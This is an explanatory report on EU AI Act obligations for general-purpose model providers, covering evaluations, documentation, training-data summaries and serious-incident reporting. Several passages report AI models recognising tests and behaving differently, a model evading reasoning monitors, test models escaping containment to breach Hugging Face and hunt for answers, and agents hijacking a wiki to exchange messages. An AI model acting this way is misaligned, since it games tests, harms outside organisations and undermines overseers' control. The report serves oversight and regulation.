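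More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators' access to equal that of highly privileged employees, and for several evaluation organisations at each company, direct communication with the board and funding that continues after an unflattering report. It would let companies redact findings only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.

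OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on model alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure on-site environment, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The projects differ considerably in length:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning could tell.
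- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, to see how well they detect behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work. This makes restricted access less misleading, because readers can tell whether the evaluators found no problems in an area or could not examine it.

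More access will not help much if evaluators have no clear question to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every internal use of the model, which a single unmonitored use would disprove.

### How testing fails

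A benchmark becomes **saturated** when leading models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer show that a new model is more capable than the last one. Contamination, where test answers get into the training data, can also produce high scores, even if the model lacks the ability being tested. A large gap between a model's results on an old test and on new tasks of similar difficulty suggests contamination. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark result if contamination exceeds a set level. Because discarding the result leaves the risk unmeasured, a provider testing for a dangerous ability should replace the test before release.

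Some models **recognise tests** and behave differently in them. For such a model, a hundred trials without harmful behaviour put a 3% upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour during tests, but no bound on the rate in ordinary use. The model's written reasoning may show that it has recognised a test by mentioning that it is probably being tested, or its behaviour may change when testers make the setting more realistic. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one, especially for a model such as Astra, which can control what it writes there when told to. More realistic tests help, as does access to the model's internal activity and records of its real use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* considers a correctly configured environment as important as the tests themselves.

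**Time pressure** affects every other part of an evaluation. Testers short of time run fewer trials, try fewer ways of eliciting the model's ability and cannot repeat a test after finding a fault. OpenAI released Astra 19 business days after announcing that it might have reached the Critical tier. Its own testing had started earlier, but an outside evaluator who received the model on the day of the announcement would have had slightly less than the Code's 20 days. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model. This gives evaluators more time, but they have to show that the released version hasn't changed in ways that matter.

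Finally, a test environment can have a **connection to the internet** that its operators don't know about. In a cyber test, a model may then attack real companies while its instructions describe the targets as simulated. Several developers reported in 2026 that models had entered outside systems during tests. The model may also find the answers online, which would make the results unreliable. The clearest signs are unexpected network traffic and references in the logs to organisations that the testers did not invent. The operators should check the isolation before each run, watch the traffic during it and be able to stop the model at once. If the model causes harm outside the test, the provider may have to report a serious incident.

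## Writing the technical documentation and the Model Report

Providers of general-purpose AI models write documentation for the AI Office, for the companies that build on their models and for the public. The AI Office is entitled to the most detail and the public to the least, so providers need to write several documents for each model.

| Document | Reader | When it is due | When the provider updates it |
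|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | When the model goes on the market | When the information changes |
| Model Report (systemic risk only) | AI Office | When the model goes on the market | When the case for accepting the risk weakens, and every six months for the most capable models |
| Information for downstream firms | Companies that build the model into their systems | When the model goes on the market | When the information changes |
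| Copyright policy | The provider's own staff, and the AI Office on request | When the model goes on the market | When its practices change |
| Training-data summary | The public | When the model goes on the market | Every six months if the provider trains on more data, or sooner after a significant change |

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

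### The technical documentation

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. For every model, the provider covers the intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. It also describes how it trained the model, on what data, and with how much compute and energy. For a model with systemic risk, the provider adds its evaluation strategies and results, its adversarial testing and an account of how the software components fit together.

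The Code's *Model Documentation Form* turns the first part of the annex into fields to fill in, and the Safety and Security chapter covers the rest. Most answers are short, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The provider also explains its main design choices and describes any methods it used to find illegal content, unlawfully processed personal data or bias in the training data.

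A signatory completes the Form by the time it releases the model but sends it to the AI Office only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for strictly necessary items. National authorities, which supervise finished AI systems, send their requests through the AI Office. They mainly need the information to check a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model.

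The signatory updates the Form when the facts change, for example when it releases a new version of the model. It keeps earlier versions of the Form for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator can still see what the company documented at release.

The Form has no field for test results. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include evaluation results even for models in the lower tier, so a provider that only fills in the Form leaves out required information. It can add the results by attaching a list of its tests, with the date, model version, conditions and score for each.

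### A sample form

Suppose a company releases Larch-70B, an invented text model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula gives a training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the model in the lower tier. The company used 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 46 days at 40% utilisation.

To estimate the energy, the company assumes that each chip drew 1.3 kilowatts on average, including its share of the server and the cooling:

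4,000 chips × 46 days × 24 hours × 1.3 kW ≈ 5.7 million kWh = 5.7 × 10^3 MWh

The Form sets a different level of precision for each reader. These are some of the company's entries:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Maximum input | 128,000 tokens | Not included | 128,000 tokens |
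| Sources of training data | Web crawling, public datasets, non-public synthetic data | Same | Same |
| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not included |
| Training time | 5 × 10^1 days; 2 × 10^5 H100 days | 1–3 months | Not included |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Not included |
| Energy used for training | 5.7 × 10^3 MWh | 5.7 × 10^3 MWh | Not included |
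| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP | Not included |
| Required hardware | Not included | Not included | Four H100 chips or equivalent |

The AI Office can check some of these figures against one another. At the stated utilisation, 2 × 10^5 H100 days correspond to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the reported 6.3 × 10^24. Rounding explains the difference. A national authority cannot do this check, because it sees the compute only to the nearest power of ten and the training time only as a range.

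The company must also explain how it measured or estimated compute and energy. The energy figure is less certain than the compute figure because it depends on the assumed 1.3 kilowatts. A company that rents its chips may not know how much power they drew. If it cannot estimate a figure because the hardware owner withholds critical information, it enters "N/A" and describes what is missing.

### The Model Report

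In the Model Report, the provider of a model with systemic risk has to convince the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also supply enough evidence for the AI Office to judge the risk for itself and possibly disagree.

The provider first describes the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and training, and how it differs from the provider's other models. It explains how people use the model, including any use inside the provider to develop, supervise or test other models. It also lists the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. Another part, often called a model specification, sets out which principles the model should follow, which take priority and which topics it should refuse. This part includes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

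The report then gives the **reasons for proceeding**. The company explains in detail why each risk is acceptable, states its safety margins and names the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. It also says who made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

In the cyber example above, the company could argue that the public version's true success rate is at most about 9%, less than half of its 20% limit. It would add that this conclusion no longer holds if someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards or new tools make the model better at finding flaws.

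The **evaluation results** must be detailed enough for the AI Office to interpret them independently. Under the measures drafted by Samwald and colleagues, the company reports every result relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares the scores with any available human results. It also describes the access and resources its own testers and the external evaluators had. The external evaluators may send their part of this information directly to the AI Office.

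The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the company from choosing only flattering examples, but five samples will often miss a problem. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the runs, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If the tool spoiled half of the runs, the chance of detecting the fault would be 97%. A 95% chance of detecting a fault that spoils 10% of runs requires 29 samples. The AI Office can demand a larger random sample, and has good reason to do so when a decision depends heavily on one test.

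**External evaluators' reports** and any independent security reviews also belong in the Model Report. The company explains why it chose the evaluators or, if it used none, why the Code allowed this. It only has to include reports that are available and that it can share without breaching existing confidentiality obligations. A strict contract could therefore keep an evaluator's full report out of the Model Report. The company would still have to disclose the relevant results, but the AI Office might not see how the evaluator interpreted them.

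The company describes all its safeguards and their limitations. For example, training the model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The company also specifies which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, from outside criminals to its own staff, and explains how the measures do so. Finally, it outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and which safeguards it will add.

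Finally, the company reports anything about the model that changes the **risk landscape**, meaning the assumptions behind risk management for advanced models. Examples include a much more efficient architecture, a training method that makes it easier to train a model across scattered computers, and written reasoning that people can no longer follow. GPT-6 Astra can evade monitors of its written reasoning when told to, which would belong here because other developers rely on similar monitors.

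### Deadlines for the Model Report

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail. A company may cover several models in one report if it could not explain its risk management for them separately.

The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must then submit an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and describing any changes in the risk landscape. For a model released on Thursday 3 September 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 24 September. During those three weeks, the AI Office would have the company's conclusions but might not have the test results behind them.

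Anything that requires a new full assessment also requires the company to update the report. It should finish the update within a reasonable time of learning about the problem. If it is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It has five business days from internal approval to give the AI Office access, so users may get the new version of the model before the AI Office gets the updated report.

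The company also updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with the same exceptions that apply to the assessment. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

The company keeps further documentation for the AI Office for at least ten years after release. It includes detailed descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations, the safeguards and, as far as the company knows, how the model works within larger systems. The company must also be able to show how it reached its main risk decisions, but it need not compile those records until the AI Office asks for them.

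### What downstream firms receive

Annex XII lists what a provider must give companies that build the model into their own systems. In the Form, this information includes the model's intended or prohibited uses, the kinds of system it suits, its licence, the hardware and software it needs, its maximum input and output sizes, and the sources and curation of its training data. The provider should offer this information without waiting for a request.

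These entries may not be enough for a risky product. Suppose a company builds software on Larch-70B that sorts job applicants' CVs. The software is a high-risk system, so the company has to check it for discriminatory results. The company receives a general description of how the provider cleaned the training data, but under the Form, only the authorities receive the description of measures against bias.

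The company can ask for more information. Under the Code, a signatory publishes contact details for such requests and provides the information a downstream firm needs to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet its own legal duties. The signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. A careful customer would request the bias tests before signing a contract, while it can still choose another model.

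### The copyright policy

The Code's Copyright chapter turns the copyright policy that the Act requires into a single document, which the company keeps current and for which it assigns responsibility within the organisation. The policy covers:

- collecting only content that the company can access lawfully, without getting around paywalls, and excluding websites known for piracy;
- respecting opt-outs, including instructions in robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away;
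- reducing the risk that the model reproduces protected works;
- giving rights holders a contact person and a way to complain.

Signatories don't have to publish the policy, although the Code encourages them to publish a summary of it. But every provider must describe its measures for respecting opt-outs in the public summary of training content.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of such a description. OpenAI designed its crawler, GPTBot, to respect robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls. It also uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites as a signal in deciding which websites to exclude. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the field where the template encourages a link to the copyright policy.

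A useful policy also covers data that the company did not collect itself. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, finds that providers rarely explain what they do when somebody takes down a public dataset over copyright, or how they keep up with new requests from rights holders. A policy could address both by naming the person who checks each dataset and setting a date for the next check.

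### The public summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the public should learn about training data. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It does not have to cover documents that a model retrieves only while answering a question.

The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

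| Source | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are such licences, and the type of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web crawling | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site and a list of the most relevant domains |
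| User data | Whether the provider used it, the type of content and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If Larch-70B's training data included 8 trillion tokens of public text, the company would have to name every public text dataset with more than 240 billion tokens.

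For crawled data, the provider lists the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list.

The summary does not reveal the exact mix of data or individual works. The total amount of text falls into one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. These bands are too broad for useful comparisons. Maynard, a blogger who collects the summaries, found a model with three billion parameters in the same top band as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

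The provider publishes the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model to the public. The AI Office can check whether the provider has filled in the template correctly and fine it if not, but it does not check whether the provider used a particular work.

OpenAI's summary for Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the release. It follows the template's structure and includes some concrete facts, such as that OpenAI trained Astra partly on output from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But it does not meet the template's requirement to list domain names. In that field, it mentions only kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites".

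In the section on user data, OpenAI answered "no" to whether it had trained Astra on interactions with "the AI model" and "yes" for its other products, which include ChatGPT. Someone who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on users' conversations.

### How published summaries score

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades these summaries against the Commission's template, which it divides into 242 items, such as whether the provider's name and contact details are present. Each item scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and important items carry more weight. The item scores combine into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people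 can find, understand and act on it).

In January 2026, the researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as a summary. The best, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In it, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

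The large developers have since published summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table based on the same method, now includes 80 summaries, 64 of them graded:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias's Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
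| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The table also lists 46 models for which the researchers consider a summary mandatory but could not find one. Some of these may be versions of a model that already has a summary. GPT-5.6 Luna has one, for example, but GPT-5.6 Sol does not.

The researchers chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that disclose more than they must, so the grades are not legal judgements. A summary can also get a high grade without containing much information. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, received an A for usefulness in the original study partly because the template requires so little information about such data. The low grades for large developers are still informative, because the template requires the domain names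 missing from their summaries.

### System cards compared with the Model Report

Many developers publish a system card or model card describing a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The Code requires a public version of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public version summarizes the risk assessment results and the safeguards, and the developer may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information if published. A model that counts as similarly safe doesn't need a public version. A good system card could serve as the public version, but not as the full Model Report.

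OpenAI's published safety material on GPT-6 Astra covers part of what a Model Report needs. It reports exploit test scores, refusal rates and a known weakness in one safeguard, but no quantified safety margin. A Model Report would need to detail that margin and state the conditions under which OpenAI's case for releasing the model would fail.

System cards also tend to leave out random samples from each test, the developer's plans for the next six months and a full account of how the developer protects the model from theft. Developers usually choose the transcripts they publish to illustrate a point, so readers cannot tell how typical the transcripts are. Cards for the leading closed models rarely give the number of parameters, the training compute or the energy use, all of which the AI Office can request through the Form.

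Training data has been another weak point. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* finds that the 2025 model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 describe the training data only very briefly, in far less detail than the Commission's template calls for. The separate summaries now provide some of the missing information.

No published study appears to have scored system cards against the final Code. Stelling and colleagues compared company documents with the Code's third draft in 2025, but they collected passages that resembled the draft measures and did not judge compliance. Two other scoring systems overlap with the Code without testing compliance with it:

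- *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on criteria similar to some of the Code's. It does not score reports on individual models.
- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores model cards and gives 60% of the weight to safety evaluations, critical risks and training data. It draws on Annex IV of the Act, which is for high-risk AI systems, not on Annex XI.

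Outsiders cannot score the Model Reports themselves unless companies publish them.

### How the documents fail

Some documents give results without test conditions. If a company reports that its model solves 5% of cyber tasks, readers also need to know the number of tasks, how many attempts the model had, the tools and computing time it could use, and which safeguards were active. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, which would make such omissions easier to spot.

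Redactions can prevent anyone from checking a conclusion. If a company removes both its risk limit and the model's score from the public version, readers learn only that the company considers the model safe. The company could instead remove the dangerous prompts and answers and keep the limit, the score and the number of trials. Outside evaluators could fill some gaps, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish.

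**Outdated documentation** is a risk when developers update their models often. OpenAI's summary for Astra applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which is acceptable only as long as the training data stays essentially the same. If OpenAI trains Astra on new kinds of data, it has to update the summary. The AI Accountability Lab also criticises Google for covering whole model families in one document despite significant differences between the models. A provider can avoid these problems by naming the exact model versions in each document and making documentation updates part of its release process.

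**Training summaries that are too general** may be of little use to their intended readers. Many providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated releases they used, so a publisher cannot look up whether its pages were in the training data. By August 2026, the researchers had found no provider that named the websites it crawled. Some had not named their crawlers either, and a website's owner needs those names to block them. Wording such as "may use" leaves open whether the company filtered the data for this particular model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that copyright was among the subjects of the Commission's first requests for information in August 2026.

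Even a complete list of sources would leave much unexplained. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset matter for accountability but remain hidden. The Model Documentation Form covers some of them, including how the provider selected and filtered the data and why it made its main design choices. But the public has no right to see the Form, so only regulators and, to a lesser extent, downstream firms benefit.

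### Trade secrets and security

Developers reply that more detail would give away trade secrets. The choice and mix of training data can be a competitive advantage, and a rival could copy it without paying for the experiments behind it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) sees this concern in the disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic made under California's training-data law. These disclosures appear designed to satisfy the law without revealing details of individual datasets.

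The concern is a good reason not to publish the exact mix, and the European Commission's template does not require providers to disclose it. Providers can also keep the names of their licensing partners and of little-known private datasets out of the summary. The Commission made these concessions but still decided that rights holders needed the main domain names, so a provider that leaves them out is disputing a decision the Commission has already made.

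Better arguments against publishing the full list are that competitors could learn which lesser-known websites a developer found worth crawling, and that an attacker could use it to decide where to plant misleading text for future models to learn from. Answering individual requests would reveal less and might help a website's owner more than a file with 200,000 names. But the template does not offer this as an alternative, and it cannot replace the list while answering is voluntary.

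Security is a stronger reason to keep the details of safeguards secret. A precise description of a filter can help people get around it, and the Code allows companies to remove such details from the public version. Security does not justify withholding them from the AI Office, which must legally keep them confidential and needs them to judge whether the safeguards work. Collecting unredacted reports on the leading models makes the AI Office an attractive target for spies, so it has to protect the reports about as carefully as the developers do.

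## Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Because the duty includes tracking, providers must actively look for incidents.

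Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets out how to report serious incidents and adds the deadlines that the Act lacks. The first prominent cases came in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act required the companies to report them.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

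- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. For example, the Act does not specify how much damage makes harm to property "serious". The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. This mismatch is less of a problem than it seems, because a model that can cause harm is usually running inside a system, such as a chatbot or an agent with tools.

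The European Commission has published draft guidance on the definition of a serious incident. It covers only high-risk AI systems, whose providers will report incidents under Article 73, but it interprets a definition that model providers also have to use. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft treats an infringement of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, as discriminatory recruitment software can.

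The AI Office's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them, but the Act's own list does not include cyberattacks. A provider that relied only on the Act could argue that it need not report a breach unless the breach also causes one of the listed harms.

### How a company finds incidents

The Code's measures, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, direct signatories to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users, downstream firms and other outsiders how to report an incident to the company or the authorities. For released models, the Code suggests further methods, such as watching software repositories and public forums for unusual patterns of use.

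A company has to prepare its records before anything goes wrong. The Code's preamble warns that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. For example, if a company deletes its agents' activity logs after 30 days and learns of a break-in six weeks after it happened, it cannot reconstruct what its model did. Companies should therefore keep logs for longer than it usually takes to discover an incident.

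### What the company records

For each serious incident, a signatory records and reports the following, to the best of its knowledge:

1. the start and end dates;
2. the harm and the people or groups affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that documents the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response;
7. anything it recommends that the authorities do;
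8. the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed;
9. related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The initial report covers the first seven points. If the company does not yet have some of this information, it notes the gap and files anyway. The draft guidance for high-risk systems also allows an incomplete first report, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). More severe incidents require more detail. The company may redact information only where other EU law requires it.

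The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a careful provider would say which it is.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to EU data protection law, where notifying the authorities of a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. A report does not give the company immunity, and the Commission can still investigate the facts in it.

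### Deadlines for the initial report

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

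The Code doesn't explain the order of its deadlines. A likely reason for the two shortest is that power cuts and break-ins can spread, so a quick warning may prevent further harm. The Code allows exceptions only in "exceptional circumstances". It sets these deadlines in "days" but uses "business days" elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. California's deadline is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours.

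The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, which may be long after the incident itself. The deadline applies if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, even if it has no proof.

The Code does not define awareness. If an engineer notices suspicious activity on Monday but doesn't tell a manager until Friday, the company could argue that it became aware only on Friday, which would nearly double the time available under a five-day deadline. A company can avoid this argument by counting the deadline from the engineer's discovery and requiring staff to pass on suspicions the same day.

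### Later reports and records

While an incident is unresolved, the company files an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. An incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks connected with it. Blocking an attacker's account therefore doesn't resolve an incident if other users could still do the same thing. The Code sets no deadline for resolving incidents, so an incident that stays open for a year could require 13 intermediate reports.

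The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and covers all nine points. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the company may report them together, but the deadlines for the first incident still apply. The company keeps its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

### An invented incident

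Suppose criminals use a signatory's model to break into the network of a group of European hospitals.

| Date | What happens | Effect under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The criminals enter the hospitals' network | No deadline yet, because the company does not know |
| 8 January | The hospitals detect the attack, shut down part of the network and call the police | Still no deadline |
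| 12 January | Investigators send the company records that match one of its customers' accounts | The company becomes aware, and the clock starts |
| 15 January | The company files its initial report and notes that it does not yet know the root cause | The five-day deadline was 17 January |
| 20 January | The company learns that a patient probably died because a hospital postponed an operation | The ten-day deadline for a death is 22 January |
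| 22 January | The company adds the death to its report | It meets the deadline |
| 12 February | The company files an intermediate report | Four weeks have passed since the initial report |
| 26 February | The hospitals have recovered, and the company has improved its safeguards and reassessed the risk | The incident is resolved |
| 20 April | The company files its final report | The 60-day deadline was 27 April |
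| 20 April 2032 | The company may delete the final report | Five years have passed |

The death leaves the company only two days to respond, because the Code's deadline runs from the date the company learned of its model's involvement in the incident. If the company had heard about the death on 25 January, that deadline would already have passed. The only workable approach would then be to count ten days from when it heard about the death, but the Code does not address this situation.

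The company also has to decide by 14 January whether the two-day deadline applies. Hospitals can be critical infrastructure, but the deadline applies only if the disruption is irreversible. Two days after the company becomes aware of the incident, nobody may know whether the hospitals can recover their records. It would be safer to file by 14 January and correct the report later.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

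In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July (*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, 2026).

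Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The company replaced the affected credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

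A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If this means that OpenAI did so by 21 July, it met the Code's five-day deadline as long as it learned of its models' involvement no earlier than 16 July. If it already knew on 13 July, when the intrusion ended, the deadline was 18 July. The dates on which OpenAI learned of its models' involvement and notified the Commission don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it reported on time.

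### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

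Anthropic told the Commission about the first cases before publishing them. It is unclear whether this was a formal report under Article 55 or an informal warning. Only a formal initial report has to cover the seven points in the Code.

Reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so Anthropic's deadline began to run only when the review found the intrusions, however old they were. A company that never searches its old logs may therefore never have to report the incidents recorded in them. The Code's duty to look for incidents is meant to prevent this, but it does not specify how often a company must review its own tests. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

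### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two earlier incidents at OpenAI became known after the Hugging Face case. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the activity, although Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before the company commented.

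Press reports conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web took this to mean a report on the wiki incident, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Regnier did not specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the one on Hugging Face. He also declined to say when the report arrived.

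The case of RubyGems, an online registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, is clearer. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

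Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious of its known incidents. That reading would be defensible if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct. Even if the researchers are right, an attempted break-in may not count as a serious incident unless it succeeded.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no public framework from OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI promised one when it confirmed the incident. On 16 September, the company announced a framework for faster reporting and disclosed more cases of its models taking unexpected actions.

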